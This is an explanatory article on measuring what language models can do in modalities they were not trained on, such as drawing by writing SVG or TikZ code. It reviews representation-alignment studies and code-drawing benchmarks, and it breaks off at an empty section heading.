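# Measuring capabilities in modalities a model was never trained on

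## What it means for a model never to have been trained on a modality

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a string of characters continues. A modality is a kind of signal, such as text, images, sound or the motor commands that move a robot. A text-only model is a language model trained on text and computer code but no raw images, audio or video. If a user asks such a model for a row of bicycles, it can still write a short program to draw them, and when an ordinary computer runs the program, the result may be recognisable.

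Evaluators can't tell from a developer's list of training modalities what a model can do with a modality missing from that list. They have to find abilities that nobody set out to create, and then determine with some confidence how far those abilities go.

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked several OpenAI models to draw pictures by writing code in four programming tools. The models included GPT-4, whose code drawing of a unicorn had already attracted attention. The researchers ran the code and measured how well the pictures matched the requests. They treated the models as text-only, but OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training data, so that label is the researchers' own. They also defined "text" broadly, as every string on the internet, including code, and much of the puzzle of how a text-only model can draw depends on that definition.

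### Tokens, training and encoders

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and gives the model a number for each. It splits words without regard to how they sound. Liao and Shi (2026) point out in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* that a word such as "boy" can be a single token, in which case the model does not receive its three letters separately.

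Pre-training is the long first stage of a model's development. The developer runs a huge number of tokens, often trillions, through the network and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability it gives to each token that came next in the data. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights further using more examples, usually fewer and chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers.

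None of this lets the model take in a photograph. For that, developers add an encoder, a second network that turns an image or a sound clip into lists of numbers. *StarVector* (Rodriguez, Puri and colleagues, 2023) did this with existing code-writing models. Its encoder splits a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each, and a small adapter network converts the lists into the form that the language model uses for its tokens. In the larger version, a picture of 384 by 384 pixels becomes 576 "visual tokens", which are placed before the text. The language model then predicts the next token as before. Because developers can add an encoder long after pre-training, "never trained on images" describes one version of a model and may be false of the next.

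### Three senses of "never trained on"

People use the phrase for three situations that support quite different conclusions.

In the strict sense, "never trained on a modality" describes a text-only model. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) tests eight such models on drawing, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 34B. If one of these models puts the roof on top of the house, it learned to do so from text.

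Some multimodal models (models trained on text and at least one other kind of signal) take images as input but never learned to output them. For example, a chatbot might be able to describe a holiday photo but not produce one. It may still draw quite well by writing code, but the drawing would be almost no evidence of what a model can learn from text, because this model has also learned from images. If the model wasn't trained to draw with code, the drawing would show that it can express knowledge from images through an output not designed for that purpose. StarVector also outputs only code that a separate program renders, but its developers trained it on exactly that kind of code, so its ability to draw is unsurprising.

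In its loosest use, "never trained on a modality" describes a model that did train on the modality, perhaps as both input and output, but not on the format or task in the test. For example, a model trained on millions of captioned photographs might have to draw using six commands that a researcher invented last month. Success would be ordinary generalisation, but an evaluator who ran only the standard image tests would still miss the ability.

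Many current models were trained on images or audio, and developers do not always disclose this. Without that disclosure, an outsider who sees a model's impressive drawing cannot tell whether the model was trained on images.

### Pictures, places and sounds written as text

Even a model that was never trained on a modality in the strict sense may have seen it represented in text. People often write down pictures, places and sounds as characters, and text corpora include the results.

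Drawings are the clearest case, because SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format in which the author names shapes and gives their positions, and a web browser paints them. Rodriguez and colleagues extracted 2.1 million SVG drawings for training from The Stack, a public collection of source code. Text can also record locations. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a sample of pages that 18.7% of documents in Common Crawl, the free web archive from which developers build many training sets, contain geographic coordinates or a street address. The paper does not count the two separately, so the share with coordinates is unknown. The coordinates also tend to be in map links and page code, which developers discard if they keep only the visible text.

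Sound can also be written as text. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which Liao and Shi used as their reference, spells "cat" as K AE T, with one symbol for each sound. ABC notation represents the notes of a tune as letters. A lower-case letter is an octave above its capital, and a digit after the letter multiplies the note's length. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) explains that a model produces such a tune token by token, as it does prose or code. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) draws on a public collection of 216,284 tunes in this notation, though the collection's existence doesn't show that any particular general-purpose model was trained on it.

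That last doubt applies generally, and the code model StarCoder2 shows why. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2024) list the file types they removed before training, which include SVG, PostScript (a language for describing printed pages) and STL (a format for three-dimensional shapes). They also dropped files with long stretches of base64, which encodes any file, including a photograph, as letters and digits. Without such a filter, a "text" corpus can contain actual images in an encoded form that a model may or may not be able to interpret. But they kept 30 gigabytes of TeX, the typesetting language in which people write TikZ diagrams, and 99 gigabytes of HTML, which can have SVG embedded in it. So StarCoder2 had less exposure to drawings written as text than one might assume, but probably still had some. Anyone who wants to know has to check each model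 separately, and the records for most commercial models are not public.

### A face as arithmetic

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) includes an SVG smiley that illustrates how reading such files could teach a model something about space. The face is a circle of radius 45 centred at (50, 50), and the eyes are circles of radius 5 centred at (35, 40) and (65, 40).

Are the eyes inside the face? The left eye lies 15 units to the side of the face's centre and 10 units away vertically, so by Pythagoras the distance is

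√(15² + 10²) = √325 ≈ 18.

Including the eye's radius, its farthest edge is about 23 units out, well short of 45. The same is true of the right eye, which is 15 units off on the other side.

Whether the eyes are in the upper half depends on SVG's coordinate convention. The origin is at the top left corner and y increases downwards, according to *Coordinate Systems, Transformations and Units*, a chapter of W3C's SVG standard. An eye at y = 40 is therefore above a centre at y = 50.

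The mouth works the same way. It is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60), pulled towards a control point at (50, 80). Halfway along, its y-coordinate is a quarter of 60, plus half of 80, plus a quarter of 60, which is 70. That puts the middle 10 units lower on the screen than the ends, so the face smiles. If the 80 were changed to 40, the middle would be at 50, above the ends, and the face would frown.

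So "the eyes are inside the face, above the middle" has become a set of facts about numbers in a string, and learning those facts can help a system predict the string. The W3C chapter also contains a face, in sample code labelled "smile". Its circle has radius 10 and centre (15, 20), with eyes at (12, 17) and (17, 17). None of these positions match the other drawing, but in both faces the eyes lie above the centre and at roughly two-fifths of the radius from it. A model trained on enough such files could lower its prediction error by learning this relation instead of the particular numbers. Whether models do this is an empirical question. The relation is hard to learn from these files because the label "smile" covers the whole drawing, and nothing in the code marks which circle is an eye. *Reason-SVG* (2025) describes the lack of notes tying concepts to particular elements as a general limitation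 of the SVG code in pre-training data.

The W3C face can also mislead an evaluator, because a model that draws a neat smiley may have worked out the layout or may be reproducing a file from its training data. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, is more likely when a test uses familiar subjects in familiar formats.

### What a low score can mean

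An indirect channel is a format that a model can already read or write, and through which it handles another modality. Examples are SVG for pictures, coordinates for maps, and phonetic spelling for speech. When an evaluator tests a text-only model on pictures or sounds, every result passes through an indirect channel, which can distort it.

Suppose a model draws the smiley with its eyes at height 60 and everything else flipped to match. On the screen the face is upside down, and a judge would mark it wrong. But the model may have placed every part correctly on the assumption that heights count upwards, as on a school graph. A low score can mean that the model lacks either the knowledge or skill with the channel, and you often can't tell which from the picture alone.

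Nedungadi and colleagues used a control to separate a model's ability to write drawing commands from its ability to plan a layout. They gave eight text-only models a canvas of 24 by 24 cells and a custom drawing interface with six basic commands, so that the models could not rely on files they had read. In one task, the prompt stated the position, size and colour of every shape, and the model only had to turn this description into commands. The researchers scored each shape by dividing the area shared by the drawing and the specification by the total area covered by either, so that 1 is a perfect match. The median score was 1.0 for every model. In the other task, the prompt named an object or a scene, and the model had to decide where things went. On a scale from 0 to 5, the stricter of two automated judges gave averages from 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B to 3.57 for GLM-4 32B. Since all eight models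 could write the commands, difficulty with the commands is a poor explanation for this spread. The researchers acknowledge that a model might still hold a sensible layout internally but fail to convert it into commands when the prompt does not describe it.

Nedungadi and colleagues then had the same models draw the same 150 prompts in SVG. The average score rose by 0.37 points, even after they reduced the SVG pictures to the same coarse grid. The models' weights had not changed between the two runs, so the gain has to come from the channel. They attribute it to familiarity, since models have read a good deal of SVG. That is plausible, though one of the works they cite is the StarCoder2 report, which describes filtering out SVG files. Placing shapes in SVG may also be easier than writing a drawing function.

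The format of the input also matters. Liao and Shi trained a probe, a simple model that reads a property from another model's internal activity, to tell whether two words rhyme. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 79.8% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. When they put slashes between the letters, so that the model had to process each word letter by letter, accuracy rose to 85.1%. An evaluator who used only ordinary spelling would have reported that the model had a weaker grasp of sound.

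Elicitation is work done to make a model show its full ability, such as better prompts, tools, more computation and fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues used a form that takes very little effort: they showed a model its own drawing code, told it that the code did not accurately represent the subject, and asked how it could do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as the stronger GPT-4. The corrected drawings also beat the best of 20 separate attempts, so extra tries alone do not explain the gain. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it would get with better elicitation. A single test cannot measure this gap because it provides only the first score.

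If contamination and luck can be ruled out, a good score sets a lower bound, a level the ability has been shown to reach, and later failures don't change that. A bad score can support an upper bound, a level the ability does not exceed, only under stated conditions, such as the channels tried, the number of attempts and the amount of fine-tuning. Working out how tight that bound can be is a separate statistical problem. For example, GPT-3.5's first drawings might have supported a modest upper bound for one attempt with one prompt, but they would have been a bad guide to what it drew after 20 rounds of feedback.

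## Why text could teach a model about sights and sounds, and where it falls short

The SVG smiley could teach a model about layout because somebody had written the layout as numbers. Most text contains no coordinates, but some researchers argue that a model trained on enough novels, manuals and forum posts will learn to represent the world much as a model trained on photographs does.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, such as a picture or a sentence. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of reality, because the data have common causes. A photograph of a beach and a sentence about it both depend on the beach, so the patterns in either can teach a model something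 about beaches.

The numbers themselves needn't match. Two networks count as similar if they place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.

### An argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues prove their claim for an idealised world, which consists of a series of separate events. Each event produces exactly one observation in each modality, and no two events produce the same one, so anybody could work back from a picture or a word to the event behind it. The learner in the proof is contrastive: it sees two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together or were picked at random. The best such learner gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to the pair's pointwise mutual information:

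PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often a and b occur together, and the bottom is how often they would do so by chance.

Suppose that in 1,000 moments of a seaside holiday, gulls are present in 100, the sea is in view in 200, and both in 80. Chance alone would put them together in 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 moments. The actual count is 4 times that, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.4. Because every event has one picture and one word, counting pictures gives the same totals as counting words. A learner trained only on the pictures and a learner trained only on the words would therefore both arrive at 1.4, and they would agree about every other pair too.

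Colour gives some support for this outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues made one map of colours from how often they appear together in photographs, and others from language models trained on text. The maps were roughly alike, and both kinds resembled the way people perceive colours. The paper also gives three reasons to expect more agreement as models grow: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better able to find a good representation, and larger models tend more strongly towards simple representations.

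Real language models break two of the proof's assumptions, including that text and images correspond one-to-one. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this and suggest that the alignment between two models is limited by each model's capacity and by the mutual information between their inputs, meaning how much one input reveals about the other. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the alignment between language and vision models.

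The theory also wrongly assumes that the model learns by judging pairs, when language models learn by predicting the next token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the theory to networks trained to predict their representation of one view of an input from another view. A text encoder of 109 million parameters trained this way aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size did. So what a model learns about the visual world depends on how it was trained as well as on the content of the text.

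### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real models using a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they found the k closest other items in each model. The pair's score is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common, and the overall score is the average over all pairs.

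With k = 4, if a picture's nearest neighbours are items {1, 2, 3, 4} and its caption's are {2, 4, 7, 9}, the two sets share items 2 and 4, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5.

With k = 10, better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so the agreement is not just chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with much left to explain.

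Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue for the second reading. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so both models will pick it. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. They compared OpenLLaMA, a text-only model, with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

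When Koepke and colleagues set k to one hundredth of the collection's size, so that it grew with the collection, the score stayed steady. The two kinds of model agree about broad categories but not about the arrangement within them. The researchers also found that, contrary to the earlier trend, recent language models that did better on reasoning tests did not align better with vision.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance on many measures, and that networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and scoring the mismatched pairs. After the correction, the correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel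 alignment, a widely used measure that compares all the pairwise similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on distances or overall shape.

Others dispute how much the correction removes. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length. Vision and language models shared many of these links even after correction, and more capable models shared more. The researchers therefore argue that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its single nearest neighbour, so this is still mostly a local measure. They also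 found that the correction can erase a trend when researchers report only the best pair of layers. When the layers were fixed in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in the larger collections at least partly to scale, since ten neighbours among millions lie much closer than ten among a thousand. Both they and Koepke and colleagues find that scores are stable when k, the number of neighbours, grows in proportion to the collection. They disagree about whether coarse agreement should be called "convergence". An evaluator can treat the coarse agreement as established but should not assume anything finer.

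### Telling a model to see or hear

All these scores come from a model that reads a caption once and writes nothing. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) let the model write first. They used six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which they describe as trained only on text. They prompted each model to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described, had it write 128 tokens, and averaged its internal activity over those tokens. They then compared the resulting neighbours with those of DINOv2 for pictures and those of BEATs, a model trained only on natural sounds, for audio.

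Having the model write about a caption raised the alignment even without a sensory instruction. For the largest model, an instruction to see raised it further for pictures and lowered it for sounds, while an instruction to hear did the opposite. Given a caption about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette, the model wrote about where people eat it when it had no instruction to see, and the caption's neighbours included a species of skink and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods. The instruction could also backfire. A caption about a laser map of "Suess", a feature on Mars, led the model to speculate about Dr. Seuss.

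Several controls help explain the effect. Rewriting the model's text without its sensory words lowered alignment. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered it, so visual vocabulary has to suit the scene. Rewriting a "seeing" text as a "hearing" text moved the alignment from pictures towards sounds. When the model read the cue but wrote nothing, the cue reduced alignment. The gain therefore depends on the description the model writes, which makes this an easy way to elicit knowledge that was in the weights but that a single reading of the caption did not bring out.

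Wang and colleagues present the alignment gains as graphs, but they give numbers for a test of task performance. A separate multimodal model captioned a set of images, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the captions alone. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers. Random guessing would score about 50%. The improvement is small and came from better use of written descriptions, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do with a scene it had no description of.

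### What writers leave out

In the gull example, suppose a diarist records every gull but rarely mentions the sea when gulls are present, because everybody knows gulls live by the sea. The diarist mentions the sea in only 10 of the 80 moments with both, but in all 120 moments with the sea and no gulls. Of these 130 mentions, 13 would coincide with a gull by chance. The actual number is 10, so the ratio is about 0.8 and the PMI is slightly negative. A learner trained on the diary would conclude that gulls tend to avoid the sea.

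Writers tend to leave out what seems obvious, which linguists call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the well-known example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. More text of the same kind will not correct the error, since its writers leave out the same things. Researchers have built collections of common-sense statements to supply what ordinary prose omits, and text written for this purpose can correct the error.

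If this is right, text-only models should do worst on the features of experience that people seldom put into words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those of thousands of people. The ratings covered general features, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, and how much people experience the thing through each sense or through actions of the hand, mouth, torso and other body parts. The researchers counted a match when they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

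They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which available information describes as trained only on language, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which also trained on images. Splitting their counts by training gives this:

| Features rated | Matches, text-only models | Matches, models also trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Sensory | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Motor | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

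Reporting bias predicts this order. A match required agreement at the level of another person, so the text-only models may have known something about smells or movements despite the zeros. GPT-4 accounts for every match in the sensory and motor rows.

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on features that people associate with vision, and that association explained about 70% of the variation in the advantage. The same analysis for Gemini and PaLM explained 26%. Training on images could explain these results, but the models in each pair also differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, performed comparably to GPT-4, which makes it harder to credit images with the whole difference.

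The study also used old models, with GPT ratings from mid-2023, and tested them in only one way. Wang and colleagues reply that a model that shows weak sensory knowledge under one prompt may show better knowledge under another, as their own results illustrate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor scores may be poor because people describe movement too rarely or because motor concepts require a body. Text that describes movement in detail could improve the scores if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

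Missing information doesn't fully explain the gap with vision. Koepke and colleagues gave language models captions of up to 500 words, but the models' alignment with vision models stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, alignment levelled off at 51–58% of the level that vision models reach with one another. Yet the fine ordering within a category was almost identical across six language models, and it differed from the visual ordering.

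### Similar geometry and usable ability

A language model might therefore know that a car is facing left without representing it as similar to other cars that face left. Its alignment score would be low, but it could still answer a question about the car correctly. The reverse can also happen, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows with networks simple enough to analyse exactly.

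Their network multiplies an input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get an internal representation, and multiplies that by a second table, W₂, to get the output W₂W₁x. Now stretch or skew the representation with any reversible transformation Q, and build the reverse of Q into the second table:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output hasn't changed, but the distances between the internal representations may have changed completely. In one demonstration, researchers arranged the representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task perfectly. It is even easier to change the function without changing the representation, by keeping W₁ and replacing W₂.

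Their proofs cover two-layer linear networks, with simulations in nonlinear ones, and language models are far more complicated. They also found that a network has much less freedom if it must keep working when noise disturbs its weights, so similar representations may still reflect something about the task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a stronger link between similarity and performance. As the similarity of two representations approached 1 in its experiments, the chance that they supported nearly equal accuracy also approached 1. High similarity was not necessary, since many pairs with low similarity also performed equally well. The paper's similarity measure is not mutual nearest neighbours, but a score of 0.16 gives no reason to think that language and vision models are near the high end of the scale.

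*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of the objection, arguing that similar internal structure does not settle what a model represents and that the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. It recommends examining how a model uses that structure in a task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes a step towards this by studying how internal activity affects outputs. It reports that directions found inside a text-only language model can be rotated into models that perceive or generate images. Two of those models, Qwen3-VL and SDXL, were trained on paired images and text, which could have produced the match, so the paper also examines 19 image classifiers that were not trained on text.

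Even with a perfect match, a model would still need an encoder, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, but the encoder should be easier to connect.

### How far the theory reaches

The theory makes transfer from text to other modalities plausible and gives some idea of where to look for it. A text-only model should do best on broad categories and on relations that people often describe, and worse on fine differences in appearance, on bodily movement, and on sounds that people struggle to describe. Wang and colleagues found lower alignment for audio than for vision, and suggest that BEATs learns low-level patterns, such as timbre, that correspond less directly to language.

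These predictions are for models trained on ordinary prose. A model trained on drawing code, musical notation or pronunciation dictionaries may be strong in areas where a model trained on novels would be weak.

These arguments don't give a numerical bound for a particular model. The ceiling that Huh and colleagues propose depends on the mutual information between two bodies of data, and outsiders usually don't know what text a commercial model was trained on. The ceiling also applies to the alignment between models' representations, and nobody has a formula for converting alignment into a test score. A text-only model that shares one or two of its ten nearest neighbours with a vision model may or may not be able to draw a bicycle, so that ability has to be tested directly.

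## Tests in which models draw by writing code

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, had GPT-4 draw a unicorn by writing TikZ code. People could recognise the result, but a single picture gave little idea of what else GPT-4 could draw and couldn't show whether its training data had included similar code.

Sharma and colleagues used thousands of drawing requests instead of a single unicorn. The requests came from 1,500 descriptions of shapes, the names of the 1,000 most common objects in a collection of labelled photographs, and 1,000 captions of everyday scenes. They asked models to draw each one with four tools: Matplotlib, a Python library for charts; Turtle, a Python tool in which a cursor draws as it moves; Processing, a graphics language built on Java; and TikZ.

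The main results cover OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Llama 2 70B, GPT-J and GPT-2 could not reliably write drawing code that ran, so the test provides almost no evidence of what they knew about how things look.

### Scoring a drawing by its caption

Sharma and colleagues scored the drawings with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which rates how well a caption fits a picture. They compared each drawing with every caption in its category and recorded where the correct one ranked. If the correct caption, "row of bicycles", fits a drawing better than about 900 of 1,000 scene captions do, the drawing scores about 90%. First place is 100%, and guessing averages 50%. The researchers also asked people to judge drawings, and these judgements had a correlation of 0.82 with CLIP's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

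This score is lenient because the correct caption only has to match the drawing better than captions for other things do. Two circles joined by a triangle might rank "bicycle" near the top if few of the other captions mention bicycles. A high rank is good evidence that a drawing is identifiable, but weaker evidence that it is accurate.

Scores fell as the requests grew more complex, from shapes to objects to scenes, though the models could still draw a birthday cake shaped like a car and a deliberately blurred picture of scooters. They did best with people, vehicles and outdoor scenes, and badly with textures, precise shapes and the places where objects touch. Every model struggled to draw digits in every tool. For complicated scenes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate in Processing and TikZ than in the two Python tools, so testing them only in Matplotlib would have underestimated both.

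In the self-correction experiment, GPT-3.5 nearly caught up with GPT-4 even though the feedback contained no information about what was wrong. The model could not see its drawings and received the same complaint every round, so any improvement had to come from information the model already had about the subject and its own code. The drawings usually gained a few features at a time, which is hard to explain if the model was reproducing one memorised picture.

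### Drawing a scene without recognising one

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize a drawing from its code. They gave people two minutes to draw an object or a scene in an interface that recorded each step as Processing code. They didn't use code from the internet because the models might have trained on it, and because its comments and variable names often give the subject away. The researchers kept the drawings that CLIP could match to their captions reasonably well, then gave each model the code and asked it to pick the right label from five options.

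| Model | Objects (162 drawings) | Scenes (113 drawings) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.136 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.228 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4 | 0.234 | 0.212 |
| Guessing | 0.2 | 0.2 |

GPT-4's score on objects corresponds to 38 correct answers. Guessing would give 32 on average, and would give at least 38 about one time in six. Only GPT-3.5's score on scenes, about 43 out of 113, is clearly above chance. So GPT-4 could draw whole scenes but could barely recognise what people had drawn. This would be very strange in a human, because people who can draw something can usually recognise a drawing of it.

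But the comparison changes both the task, from writing drawings to reading them, and the source of the drawings, from the models themselves to people. A model that draws a bicycle can choose tidy circles and label them "wheel" in its code, while a person's two-minute sketch reaches the model as a long list of unlabelled strokes. Sharma and colleagues found that the models failed particularly on unusual depictions. Giving each model its own drawings with the labels removed would have shown whether the difficulty came from reading drawings or from the way people draw.

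A model may draw well even if it scores poorly at recognizing drawings. A related gap appears in models that trained on images and can produce them directly. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), one such model reproduced well-known film posters from memory, but made over seven times as many factual errors when describing them in words.

### Using the drawings to train a vision network

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the drawings were useful for understanding photographs. They blended about 80,000 of the language models' drawings, six at a time, to make 1.3 million pictures, and trained a vision network on these from scratch, without labels. They then froze the network and trained a single added layer to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories.

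The network reached 36.2% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for an untrained network and 55.6% for one first trained on real photographs. Training on images from Shaders-21k, a large collection of graphics programs written by people, gave 44.8%. A network can evidently learn a lot that is useful for photographs from textures and patterns alone, so the 36.2% result is not good evidence that the drawings contain knowledge of real objects.

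Mixing the language models' drawings with the Shaders-21k images provides better evidence. The mix gave 46.0%, about one point more than Shaders-21k alone. Leaving out GPT-4's drawings still gave 45.8%, so most of this small gain did not depend on GPT-4.

GPT-4 was probably not a text-only model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), GPT-4 and the version that reads images had the same training process, which began with next-word prediction on a large dataset of text and images. Sharma and colleagues used the version that did not accept images, but it may still have been trained on them. GPT-4's drawings are therefore poor evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. GPT-3.5, which was apparently trained only on language, and the eight text-only models that Nedungadi and colleagues tested provide better evidence. Oddly, if GPT-4 did learn from images, this did not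 visibly improve its ability to interpret human sketches.

### A newer model with better tools

By October 2026 the drawings had improved greatly. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) introduced AgentDrawBench, a set of 200 drawing requests ranging from photographic scenes to diagrams. They tested models as agents that could write code, run it, look at the result and revise it over several turns. They compared their main model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-2, two OpenAI models built to generate images directly.

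Each request came with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about objects, counts, positions, wording and layout. An AI model that reads images answered the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Astra scored 85.8% when it drew by writing JavaScript for the Canvas 2D drawing interface, compared with 68.8% for gpt-image-1 and 90.7% for gpt-image-2.

A separate comparison used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether Astra's or gpt-image-1's picture was better for each request. The preference rate counts a tie as half a win.

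| Type of request | Checks met, Astra with Canvas 2D | Checks met, gpt-image-1 | Preference rate for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 76.5% | 76.8% | 13.0% |
| People and organic subjects | 81.1% | 80.1% | 6.0% |
| Objects and 3D | 82.0% | 67.1% | 24.4% |
| Stylised illustration | 88.5% | 74.7% | 35.2% |
| Design and symbols | 94.6% | 58.1% | 92.0% |
| All requests | 85.8% | 68.8% | 47.7% |

In pictures of people, Astra and gpt-image-1 met about the same share of checks, but the judge nearly always preferred gpt-image-1. A portrait can have the right number of people, in the right clothes, on the correct side of the table, and still look wrong. When Gemini compared particular qualities, Astra won 77.6% of the time on typography but only 15.4% on anatomy and 13.1% on materials. Depending on the score used, an evaluator could report that Astra draws people about as well as gpt-image-1 or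 far worse.

All these scores come from AI judges, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people checked few of them. They showed Gemini each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same picture twice. This corrects for a preference for whichever picture comes first, but not for other preferences that people don't share. Sharma and colleagues had at least compared CLIP's rankings with human judgements.

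Astra's results also measure something different from GPT-3.5's. Astra can read images, which Zhou and colleagues showed it during the tests, and it presumably learned to do so from images. Its drawings are therefore not evidence about an unseen modality. At most they are evidence about an untrained output format, and they may not be even that, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on drawing code. Zhou and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, which met 64.6% of the checks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which met 74.7%, but don't state whether either was trained on images.

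### Drawing blind, drawing longer and changing tools

Astra could normally look at its picture after each turn. Zhou and colleagues repeated the Canvas 2D test without ever showing Astra its picture, though it still received the results of running its code. It met 83.0% of the checks in this blind condition, compared with 85.6% in the matching run with visual feedback.

So Astra can work out nearly all of a layout without seeing the picture. But it was blind only during the test, after training had taught it to read images, so the result doesn't show what a model that had never been trained on images could do. Code also lets a model measure a picture without seeing it. In one run, Astra had its program calculate the width of a headline in two sets of fonts, 583.8 and 581.2 pixels, before it drew any text. The blind comparison also covers only the checklist, so it doesn't show how much seeing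 the picture helps with anatomy or light.

Giving Astra more time made little difference. The researchers allowed four times the standard budget and up to 48 responses instead of 12, and told the model to keep refining whenever it stopped early. The share of checks met rose from 85.6% to 86.8%. Gemini preferred the longer runs 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

It would be easy to read this plateau as the limit of Astra's ability. But the tool made a much larger difference than the budget:

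| Tool | Checks met by Astra |
|---|---|
| Canvas 2D | 85.8% |
| SVG | 83.2% |
| Blender, a 3D modelling program | 76.8% |
| Simple shapes | 71.5% |

The gap between Canvas 2D and simple shapes is over 14 points for the same model and requests. Some of it may come from differences in budget and feedback, which the researchers did not match across tools. Still, testing Astra only with simple shapes would have greatly underestimated its ability, and a plateau in one tool is at most an upper bound for that tool. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, also found that the tool affected results. When its main model switched from individual drawing commands to SVG, with no change in training, the average recognisability rating of its drawings rose by 0.07, to 0.40. Drawings by people averaged 0.53.

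A single sentence in the instructions can change a model's result. In an early version of the simple-shapes test, the instructions didn't mention that the program would carry out commands in the order the model listed them. Astra drew one shape per turn, and 3 of 9 trial runs reached the turn limit with the picture unfinished. After the researchers added a sentence explaining this, Astra issued between 20 and 64 commands per turn and no run reached the limit. Anyone who hadn't read the transcripts would have blamed the unfinished pictures on a lack of drawing ability.

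### The same picture through different tools

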